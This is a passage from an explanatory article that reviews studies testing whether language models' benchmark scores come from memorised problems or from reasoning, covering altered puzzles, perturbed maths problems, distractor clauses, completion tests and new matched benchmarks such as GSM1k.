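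The results on the private questions are also evidence against memorisation as the main cause. The average relative drop was 57% on MMLU in English and 50% on the private questions in Spanish, which the models are unlikely to have seen. If the drop came mostly from models no longer being able to use remembered answers, it should have been much smaller on the private set. The seven-point difference may reflect contamination, but the two sets also differ in subjects and level. If memorisation were the main cause, translation should also have reduced the drop, since the models were less likely to have seen the translated questions, but the average drop was slightly larger on the translated version of both sets.

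In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to 100 medical questions and had a clinician check the altered versions. The test used only 68 of them. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and if the best option is removed, the second best may become a defensible answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made their replacements automatically, so some of their altered questions may have this flaw.

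Bedi and colleagues told six models to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the altered version requires the solver to be confident enough to reject all the other options, while in the original it can pick the most plausible option without being sure of it.

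Guessing alone can make a solver score lower on the altered questions, even if it has memorised nothing. Suppose a solver knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It will score 70% on the originals. If it chooses "None of the other answers" only when it knows that the others are wrong, it will score 60% on the altered questions.

People also find multiple-choice questions harder when "none of the above" is an option. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* reaches this conclusion through theoretical analysis and notes that nearly all published experiments agree. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, summarises research in which people avoided the option when it was correct, even on questions they could have answered without any options. Little's own experiments found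 no significant effect on accuracy when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU. Scores fell sharply when "None of the above" was the correct answer, but changed little when it replaced a wrong option. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%, relative drops of 28% and 33%. The paper cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%, a relative drop of 32%. The students answered different questions, so the close match is partly luck, but their result shows that memorisation by the models isn't needed to explain a drop of this size.

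The drop also depended on the subject. It was roughly 15% to 20% in mathematics, but about half or more in business ethics. A solver can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and see that it isn't listed, whereas an ethics question requires judging each option separately, and the least bad one can look correct.

Tam and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on questions of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong option. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The model seems to have become more likely to choose "None of the above", whether or not it was correct, without learning much about the subjects.

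## What happens when a familiar-looking problem needs a different solution?

A solution template can still give correct answers when only a problem's names and numbers change. A tester can detect it by keeping the look of a well-known problem but changing how it must be solved, as with the reversed comparison in the apple problem. The template then gives a wrong answer that the tester can predict.

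Other wrong answers are harder to interpret. The changed problem may be harder than the original. It may also look so odd that the solver mistakes the change for a typo and answers the question it thinks the tester meant. Reverse tests have produced some very large drops in score, and both explanations account for part of them.

### Classic puzzles with a twist

For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 annotators collect simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level, and change a phrase or so in each to make the usual solution wrong. The resulting benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

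The team tested each model five times on each problem. They also repeated the test after telling the model that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that it should follow the problem's literal meaning.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
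| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve, which exaggerates the drops, but only slightly when they are this large. Greater difficulty doesn't explain the drops well either, because many of the altered problems are easier than the originals. These models, all from early 2025 or before, often applied the familiar solution to a problem it didn't fit.

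It is less clear whether the models overlooked the changes or took them for mistakes. The instruction was meant to settle this. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models weren't just correcting apparent typing errors, because the instruction reduced the average drop only from 52 to 47 points. But 32 of the altered text problems have no solution, and its guarantee that a problem is correct could suggest that there is one. Asking how long the cars take to meet already implies that they will. Even so, these 32 problems can explain at most 20 points of any model's drop, because they make up a fifth of the set.

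Yan and colleagues report that o1 also failed the car problem in English. Their translation says the cars "travel in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving towards each other, so this failure isn't good evidence of recitation.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. They report that leading models were almost perfect on the originals. Three human graders judged that o3 got 59.7% of the altered versions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since o3, which does this, solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 failed.

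Some answers contain details that make sense only for the original puzzle. In a classic riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must have starved to death. In the altered version, the lions haven't eaten for three days, but a model still chose them and explained that they would probably be dead. A lion can survive three days without food, so the model had almost certainly taken the explanation from the original.

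In another puzzle, one model corrected the question. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 3/4, but one of them first wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It had detected the strange wording and interpreted it as many people would, since nobody can randomly pick from a single option.

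The scores also depend on the expected answers, some of which are debatable. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any of its fur wet, and the expected explanation is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told their graders to reject any answer that didn't match the expected one, even if it was plausible. o3's failures on 40% of the puzzles therefore include misapplied solutions, charitable readings of the puzzle and reasonable alternative answers, which the score doesn't separate.

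Changing the prompt can reduce these failures. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five smaller models to read each puzzle twice, avoid memorised solutions and make no assumptions about missing information, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The best model, a Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. It still failed more than two fifths of the puzzles, so telling a model not to use a memorised solution doesn't reliably stop it from doing so.

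### When the old method stops working

Answers to harder mathematics problems are less open to dispute. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed each of 279 problems from the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark in two ways. They made a simple change that keeps the original method of solution and a hard change that no longer allows that method to work. Both change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the variants, and a second student checked each answer.

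In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit next to one another. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must also present second, which has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

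Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this variant in half of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. These are the overall results for some of the 18 models:

| Model | Originals | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
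| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The hard variants are deliberately more difficult than the original problems. Some have polynomials of higher degree, and others have numbers too large to allow checking every case. The drop therefore doesn't measure how often models misapply a familiar method.

To estimate how often memorisation causes these errors, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, all to hard variants of problems whose easier version the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. In about a fifth of its attempts at hard variants, o1-mini failed despite having solved the easier version. If 40% of those failures came from memorised methods, they would make up about 8% of all its attempts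 at hard variants. This estimate is rough because it rests on only eight of the o1-mini solutions they read.

Even these errors may not all come from memory. Another original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, and its hard variant asks for the smallest integer that satisfies a similar one. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the two solutions, 10 and 13, and gave both instead of just 10. Huang and colleagues attribute this to memory of the original question, but a solver could also forget the word "smallest" after a page of algebra. They could have tested this by writing entirely new problems that also ask for the smallest integer and counting how often models made the same mistake.

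The original problem can mislead models, and putting it in the prompt with its solution shows this more directly. With this help, models solved some hard variants they had failed before, but failed others they had solved without it. The two effects nearly cancelled, so most models gained less than 5 points. Some answers would change on any second attempt, but the same help generally improved the models' results on the simple variants, where the old method still works.

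The simple variants also showed that an older model, MetaMath-13B, was recalling specific problems. It solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from MATH's test set. After the simple change, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems, so its advantage on the training problems had depended almost entirely on their exact details. By contrast, o1-mini solved 94% of the training originals and 93% of their simple variants.

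An earlier dispute was also about whether a changed problem requires an extra skill. In a letter-string analogy, the solver learns that abc becomes abd and must apply the same change to ijk, which gives ijl. Lewis and Mitchell reported in 2024 that GPT models did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled, while people's scores stayed high. Webb and colleagues replied the same year that the scrambled version also requires finding a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at. They found that GPT-4 could solve such problems when allowed to write and run code.

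### The same plan in a new setting

A tester can also keep the plan of a solution and change everything the plan is applied to. A solver that understands the plan can then carry it out again, but a template tied to the original formulas fails. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2025) did this in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for North American university students. About three quarters of these problems ask for a proof.

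Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, has five variants of each problem. Four only rename the variables:

- descriptive names, such as "populationDensity"
- unrelated words, such as "walnutVioletTerrace"
- misleading mathematical terms, such as "primeOrder"
- random strings, such as "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v"

The fifth is a rewrite with a new setting and usually a new answer. A language model produces it by breaking the official solution into steps and labelling each with its method. The model then replaces the mathematical object at the start, carries the change through every step, and writes a question to match the new solution.

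A problem from 1938 asks for the shape of a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. With a fixed surface area, which shape has the greatest volume? Both the original and the rewrite use r for the radius and h for the height of the cylinder in their solutions:

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cylinder with two cones of height h | Cylinder with one cone of height h/2 |
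| Fixed area | 2πrh + 2πr√(h² + r²) | 2πrh + πr√(h²/4 + r²) + πr² |
| Volume | 5πr²h/3 | 7πr²h/6 |
| Best ratio h/r | 2/√5, or about 0.894 | About 1.552 |

The plan has five steps in both versions: write down the area and volume, use the fixed area to eliminate a variable, differentiate, check the endpoints, and state the best ratio.

The renamed versions of this problem don't test the effect of renaming variables. The variables r and h appear only in the solution, so all four "renamed" questions are word for word the same as the original. Any difference in a model's results on them is due to chance. If many problems are like this, the benchmark underestimates the effect of renaming on questions that do contain variables.

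Hao and colleagues tested 18 models, with one attempt at each question, and used a language model to grade the solutions. These are the results for the five that did best on the originals:

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated words | Misleading | Random strings | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
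| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 42.6% | 39.0% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 27.6% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 38.5% | 40.4% | 29.1% |

Across all 18 models, accuracy fell by less than a point on average with descriptive names, by about 3 points with each of the other kinds of name, and by about 10 points on the rewrites. Long strings are awkward to use in a proof, so the 3-point drop does not necessarily mean that models had memorised the usual symbols. In a small trial with 100 randomly renamed problems, o3's accuracy rose from 48% to 58% when it was told to change the variables back to clear symbols, although this difference could be due to chance.

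A newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, handled the changes no better. On a sample of 100 problems, its score fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with random strings and from 56.6% to 32.9% on the rewrites. The second comparison covers only 76 of the problems, mainly because the model often returned no valid solution to a rewrite.

Hao and colleagues also report that, for problems the 18 models had solved, the models failed 34% of the renamed versions and 57% of the rewrites. These figures look far worse than the drops in accuracy because they cover only solved problems.

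### Are the rewrites harder?

A rewrite can follow the same plan as its original and still take more work. In the original buoy problem, the fixed area gives a simple formula for h, and the best radius then follows from a single fourth power. In the rewrite, the extra term for the base spoils this simplification. The solver has to square an awkward equation and arrives at

15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0, where k = h/r,

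which has no neat solution. The plan is the same, but there are more places to go wrong.

Hao and colleagues call their rewrites mathematically equivalent to the originals, but they don't claim that they are equally hard. They had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compare the difficulty of each original and its rewrite, without telling it which was which or how the tested models had done. It rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally hard.

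On those 537, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. Renaming the variables in the same problems lowered it by between 0.2 and 2.0 points. The average drop on the remaining 514 must have been about 17 points. A language model can misjudge difficulty, but the difference between the two groups suggests that most of the overall drop comes from rewrites that are harder than their originals.

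Faulty rewrites may account for some of the rest. The system accepted a rewrite only if five judges approved it in two consecutive rounds. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed rewrite would have less than a one in ten billion chance of passing. This assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, but all five were copies of o3, so they probably tended to miss the same flaws. People also checked a tenth of the accepted rewrites and found no substantive errors.

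Yet at least one published rewrite asks for a proof of something false. The original splits the series for eˣ into three parts,

u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …
v = x + x⁴/4! + x⁷/7! + …
w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + x⁸/8! + …

and asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and asks for a proof that the same expression equals 8. It does at x = 0, but at x = 1 it is about 8.008. Hao and colleagues present o3's failure on this rewrite as an example of a model abandoning a plan that had worked, but no valid proof exists.

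They discuss three other rewrites that o3 failed after solving the original, and each has a problem of its own:

- One asks for the length of "the segment" between two points on a curve. o3 calculated the straight-line distance, which is a natural reading, but the expected answer is the length along the curve.
- One moves a problem about a line into many dimensions and describes a plane that isn't unique.
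- One original let the solver choose between two tasks, and o3 chose the one about quadratic equations. The rewrite offers only a harder version of the other task.

These examples come from problems that o3 failed, so they probably contain more faults than the benchmark as a whole. But the accuracy drop consists of such failures, so even a modest number of faulty rewrites could explain much of the 3.4-point drop that remains when the difficulty seems equal.

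### Giving the model an expert's first steps

Hao and colleagues suggest that models fail on renamed problems because they lose track of what the symbols stand for, and on rewritten problems because they fail to transfer the solution plan. They tested this by giving models the beginning of a correct solution.

The researchers had four models retry variants that each had failed after solving the original problem. In one condition, the model got no help. In another, it got the start of the expert solution to that variant, usually up to the first displayed equation and always cut off before anything that might reveal the answer. For the renamed problems, the researchers also tried giving the model the start of its own correct solution to the original, with the new names filled in.

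| Variant | No help | Start of model's own solution | Start of expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 26.7% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| Unrelated words | 22.8% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Misleading names | 24.8% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Random strings | 23.6% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| Rewrite | 15.8% | – | 23.3% |

About a quarter of the failures on renamed problems disappeared on a second attempt without help, so chance had caused many of them. The expert start then fixed another 12 to 19 percentage points of the renaming failures, but only about 7 points of the rewrite failures. Hao and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of failure can be fixed to different degrees.

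The contrast between the renamed problems and the rewrites is weaker than it looks. The expert start multiplied the success rate by 1.5 to 1.8 on the renamed problems and by 1.5 on the rewrites. On the renamed problems, the model succeeded only with the expert start in 90 cases and only without it in 28, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. On the rewrites, the counts were 15 and 6, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. With so few rewrites, chance could easily produce the difference between these ratios.

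Giving a model the start of its own solution, written in the new names, helped only a little overall, and the gain wasn't statistically significant. This also fits poorly with the idea that new names mainly make a model lose track of the symbols, because then its own start should have helped too. The models may have lacked a good plan, which an expert's opening often supplies by choosing suitable coordinates or stating the form of the answer. Hao and colleagues didn't test whether the expert start would repair just as many failures on unaltered problems, so the experiment can't show that renaming caused the failures that the expert start repaired.

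### An irrelevant clause

A problem's wording can also lead a solver to apply a familiar step that isn't needed. Suppose the apple problem says that Nora picked 12 apples, "3 of which were smaller than average". Lena still picked 14, but a solver that subtracts the 3 gets 9 apples for Nora, 4 for Sam and 8 for Lena.

Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-NoOp by taking questions from GSM-Symbolic and adding a clause that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models lost up to 65%. These drops were much larger than those from new names or numbers, and they became the best-known evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

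A 2026 rerun suggests that many failures of this kind come from ambiguous questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 made new ones by adding a clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, following the published examples. The 945 usable questions lowered accuracy by almost as much as the original set had.

GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. On those 117, the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) lost 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

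One rejected clause, for example, says that officials later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That changes the player's total, so a model that adjusts its answer is right and the answer key is wrong. With other clauses, a solver could reasonably assume that a questioner who mentions a number wants it used.

The rerun doesn't show how much of the original drop came from ambiguity. Its clauses may differ from those in GSM-NoOp, although the similar drop before filtering suggests the two sets are comparable. With 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test could miss a drop of 3 or 4 points but not one of 30 points.

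The filter is a bigger problem. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The two models agreed only weakly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, so the result depends less on one judge. But some of the decisions look inconsistent. GPT-5.5 accepted a clause about unpaid leave in an earlier month but rejected one about last month's price and one about the weight of last season's bags, though most people would probably ignore all three.

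Using a language model to filter the questions may also hide the weakness the test is meant to measure. If language models tend to treat stray numbers as relevant, a model judge will reject the clauses that mislead other models most, leaving the questions that models handle easily. Having people solve the 945 questions would separate the two explanations for the models' failures. If people also disagree about the answer, the clause is ambiguous. If people agree but the models fail, the models have used a number they should have ignored.

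## How can one tell whether a model has seen the original?

A drop in accuracy on variants doesn't show that the originals were in a model's training data, because the variants may be harder. A small drop doesn't show that the originals were absent, either.

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems of some kind by working them out, and also remembers the answers to a share *m* of the originals, easy and hard alike. Its accuracy is m + (1 − m)a on the originals and a on equally hard variants with new answers, so the accuracy drop is

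m(1 − a).

A model that can work out half of the problems and remembers 20% of the answers loses 10 points when the problems are altered. One that can work out 95% and remembers half of the answers loses only 2.5 points, a drop that slightly harder arithmetic in the altered problems could also cause.

Better evidence of exposure comes from results that a model would be unlikely to produce without having seen the original.

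### Puzzles from a known training set

A researcher who trains the model knows what it has seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Ava would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave, which makes Ava's statement true and Ava a knight.

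A program can change one statement and compute the new solution. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", he must be telling the truth, because a lie would mean both are knights. Ben is now the knight and Ava the knave, so a solver that repeats the old answer gets both wrong.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on puzzles with two to eight characters, usually 1,000 of each size. They then tested the models on the training puzzles, on altered versions and on new puzzles. Their memorisation score is

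A × (1 − C),

where A is accuracy on the unaltered puzzles and C is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 400 of those after the change, A is 0.9, C is 0.44 and the score is 0.5. In other words, it solved 500 of the 1,000 puzzles only in their original form. The actual scores on the eight-character training puzzles were around this level.

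A model with no memory of the puzzles can still score above zero. If it solved each puzzle, altered or not, with an independent probability p, it would score p(1 − p), which can reach 0.25. Xie and colleagues therefore also altered puzzles that they had kept out of training. The models generally solved more of the training puzzles than of the held-out ones, but when a statement changed, they also failed a larger share of the training puzzles they had solved. Both groups had the same kinds of changes, so the difference points to memorisation.

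The models also got better at puzzles they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-character puzzles, compared with almost none before. Each eight-character puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing can't explain the result, and there are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so remembered answers can't explain it either.

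As training went on, Llama's memorisation score rose, although the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles when they were changed. Both can happen because the model solves more puzzles overall. Suppose it first solves 200 of 1,000 puzzles and fails 140 of those after a change. That is 70% of the solved puzzles and 14% of all the puzzles, which gives a score of 0.14. If it later solves 900 and fails 450 of those after a change, the share falls to 50% but the score rises to 0.45. The model has then memorised more puzzles and also become better at solving them.

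The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the MATH test set in 2026 didn't improve in this way. But they started with no mathematical ability, whereas Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini had already trained on huge amounts of text. What a model learns from the problems it memorises seems to depend a lot on what it can already do, and probably on how varied the problems are.

### Returning the old answer

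Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers have to look for traces of it in a model's output. A model that gives the old answer to a changed question may have seen the original. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes questions by swapping the answer with one of the given numbers. The reversed apple problem gives Lena's 14 apples and asks how many Nora picked, so the answer is 12. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the new questions and checked that each had a single answer, equal to the hidden number.

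These are the shares of responses, across all the models tested, that gave the old answer:

| Source of the reversed problems | Year | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with the original question left in | 2021 | 5.7% |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 2021 | 2.9% |
| MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K | 2022 | 1.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 2024 | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 2025 | 0.4% |
| AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic and common sense | 2026 | 0.2% |

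The first row is the least informative. It comes from a simpler procedure that hides a number and adds a question about it, but leaves the original question in place. A model that answers the original question instead of the new one can give the old answer without remembering anything.

The rates are lower on newer benchmarks, which Zhao and colleagues consider consistent with memorisation, since models have had less chance to train on recent problems. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in kind of answer. GSM8K and MATH-500 both date from 2021, yet one rate is twice the other. Each AIME set has at most 30 problems, so if the models gave the old answer to a single problem a third of the time, that would be enough to produce the 1.1%.

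Reversing a problem also puts the old answer into the question. A model that answers that Nora picked 14 apples may only be repeating a number from the question. This may be rare, because the rate was 1.8% on GSM-Symbolic, whose variants don't have to mention the old answer. A correct reply is also ambiguous, because the hidden 12 is in the original text and a model that has memorised the text can supply it.

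In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, stated that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. The correct result is 99, while 20 was the answer to the original problem. An arithmetic slip would be unlikely to produce 20, but the reversed question should also have contained that number, so the model may have taken it from there. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation "suggestive rather than conclusive".

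Reversing the problems didn't consistently lower accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 41.4%. On AIME 2025, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 16.4% to 43.6%, perhaps because the hidden numbers were often easier to find or guess than the original answers.

Zhao and colleagues also used reversed problems for training. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 GSM8K problems, plus either a reversed version or a second copy of each. By their count, the reversed problems gave better results in 17 of 24 comparisons. Many of the gains were small, and seven of the 17 were on the AIME exams, where no model scored above 4%. On GSM8K itself, the second copies worked slightly better for three of the four models.

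Liu and colleagues used a program to change one number in each grade-school question, usually by adding 1 or 2. The program left years and fractions alone. The changed question doesn't normally contain the original answer, but when the models had to answer immediately, they gave that answer to about 30% of the changed questions in most languages.

This figure measures something different from the far lower rates for reversed problems. Liu and colleagues report pass@10, which gives each model ten attempts at a question and counts the question if any attempt produces the old answer. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of producing it, about a third of the questions would count.

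Some of the matches may be near misses. Adding 1 to a number often changes the answer only slightly, so a model that estimates the result without writing out the steps could give the old answer by accident. The differences between languages fit this explanation, since the smallest model returned the old answer to 31% of the questions in English and 52% in Swahili, although the published problems are in English and the model has presumably seen far less Swahili. A tester could check this by counting how often the model gives the new answer to the unchanged question. If the errors are only near misses, this should happen about as often as the model gives the old answer to the changed question.

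### Completing a problem from its first words

A more direct test leaves out the end of a problem and asks the model to continue. Mathematical skill helps little, because the missing words could usually be almost anything. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models the opening of problems from several benchmarks. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

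The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could still complete 39.2% of the problems when given only their first 40%. The fall to zero on the newest benchmarks rules out the explanation that the model is just good at guessing how competition problems continue. These results are much stronger evidence of exposure than any drop on variants. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

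A model given most of a problem's text can sometimes complete the rest without having seen the problem before. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the problems and Llama 10.0%, although the exam took place after both models were released. Competition problems often end with stock phrases about the form of the answer, which a model can guess. A tester therefore needs to compare the results with those on new problems, or with those of a model that hasn't seen the old ones.

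A model that can't complete the text of a problem from its opening may still have trained on it. The problem may have appeared in the training data too few times for the model to reproduce it, or only in a translated or reworded form. Even if the model can complete the text, it may solve the problem rather than recall the answer when given the whole text.

Wu and colleagues examined the suspicious gains from reinforcement learning with random rewards to find out whether the exposure affected scores. This training noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but barely changed Llama's score or lowered it. Qwen may have been better at mathematics and needed less guidance, or the training may have made it easier for the model to retrieve answers it had already memorised.

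Wu and colleagues repeated the training on random arithmetic expressions that a program had just generated, each with five or ten steps. Here only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

They also propose a mechanism. The training method limits how far each update can move a token's probability, to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel out within these limits, but beyond them the updates pull the probability back on average. A token with a probability of 0.5 can go above 0.6 or below 0.4, so it can be pulled back in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't go past its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so it can only be pulled back up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already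 confident about, which for a memorised problem includes the answer.

A model can also be confident because it has calculated well, so this mechanism doesn't depend on memorisation. The comparison is also weak because strings of arithmetic with long decimal answers are very different from MATH problems, and the team had to use a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model scored much higher without the usual chat format. New competition problems would have made a better control. The completion test doesn't have these weaknesses, and is enough to show that Qwen's scores on MATH-500 are an unreliable measure of reasoning.

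### New problems of the same kind

Another way to estimate the effect of exposure is to write a new benchmark that matches the old one and compare models' scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote all 1,205 problems of the new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Unlike variants, these problems have no originals that a model could recognise.

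The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then ran two checks with people. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a separate test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, this test could miss a difference in difficulty of about 10%, but the results don't suggest that the new problems were harder.

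The models with the largest drop scored 8% lower on the new problems, called GSM1k. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the models that did worse solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them, so it wasn't relying only on remembered answers.

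Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the drops were due to exposure. For each model, they calculated how probable it found the text of the GSM8K test problems, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that found the text more probable tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Some models didn't fit the pattern at all:

- The Llemma models found the text highly probable, and a few GSM8K problems were in their published training data, but they had almost no drop.
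- A version of Mistral 7B called Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but found the text fairly improbable. Its training used automatically generated feedback on solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves.
- Mixtral 8x22B found the text least probable of all the models and its instruction-trained version found it most probable, yet their drops were similar.

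A developer can also cause a drop without leaking any test problems, for example by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. The gap between GSM8K and GSM1k measures all these effects together. Some developers also train on rewritten test items, which can raise scores without leaving the exact text in a model's memory.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy did not drop on new problems. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company removed test problems from the training data of just this one model. A better explanation is that Mistral Large had also seen the test problems but was strong enough to solve new ones equally well. This fits the formula m(1 − a), which gives a drop near zero when a is close to 1.

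Zhang and colleagues kept the new problems in GSM1k private at first but committed to releasing them by June 2025 at the latest. Once the problems are released, a model can train on them just as it can on GSM8K.

### Problems that nobody had solved

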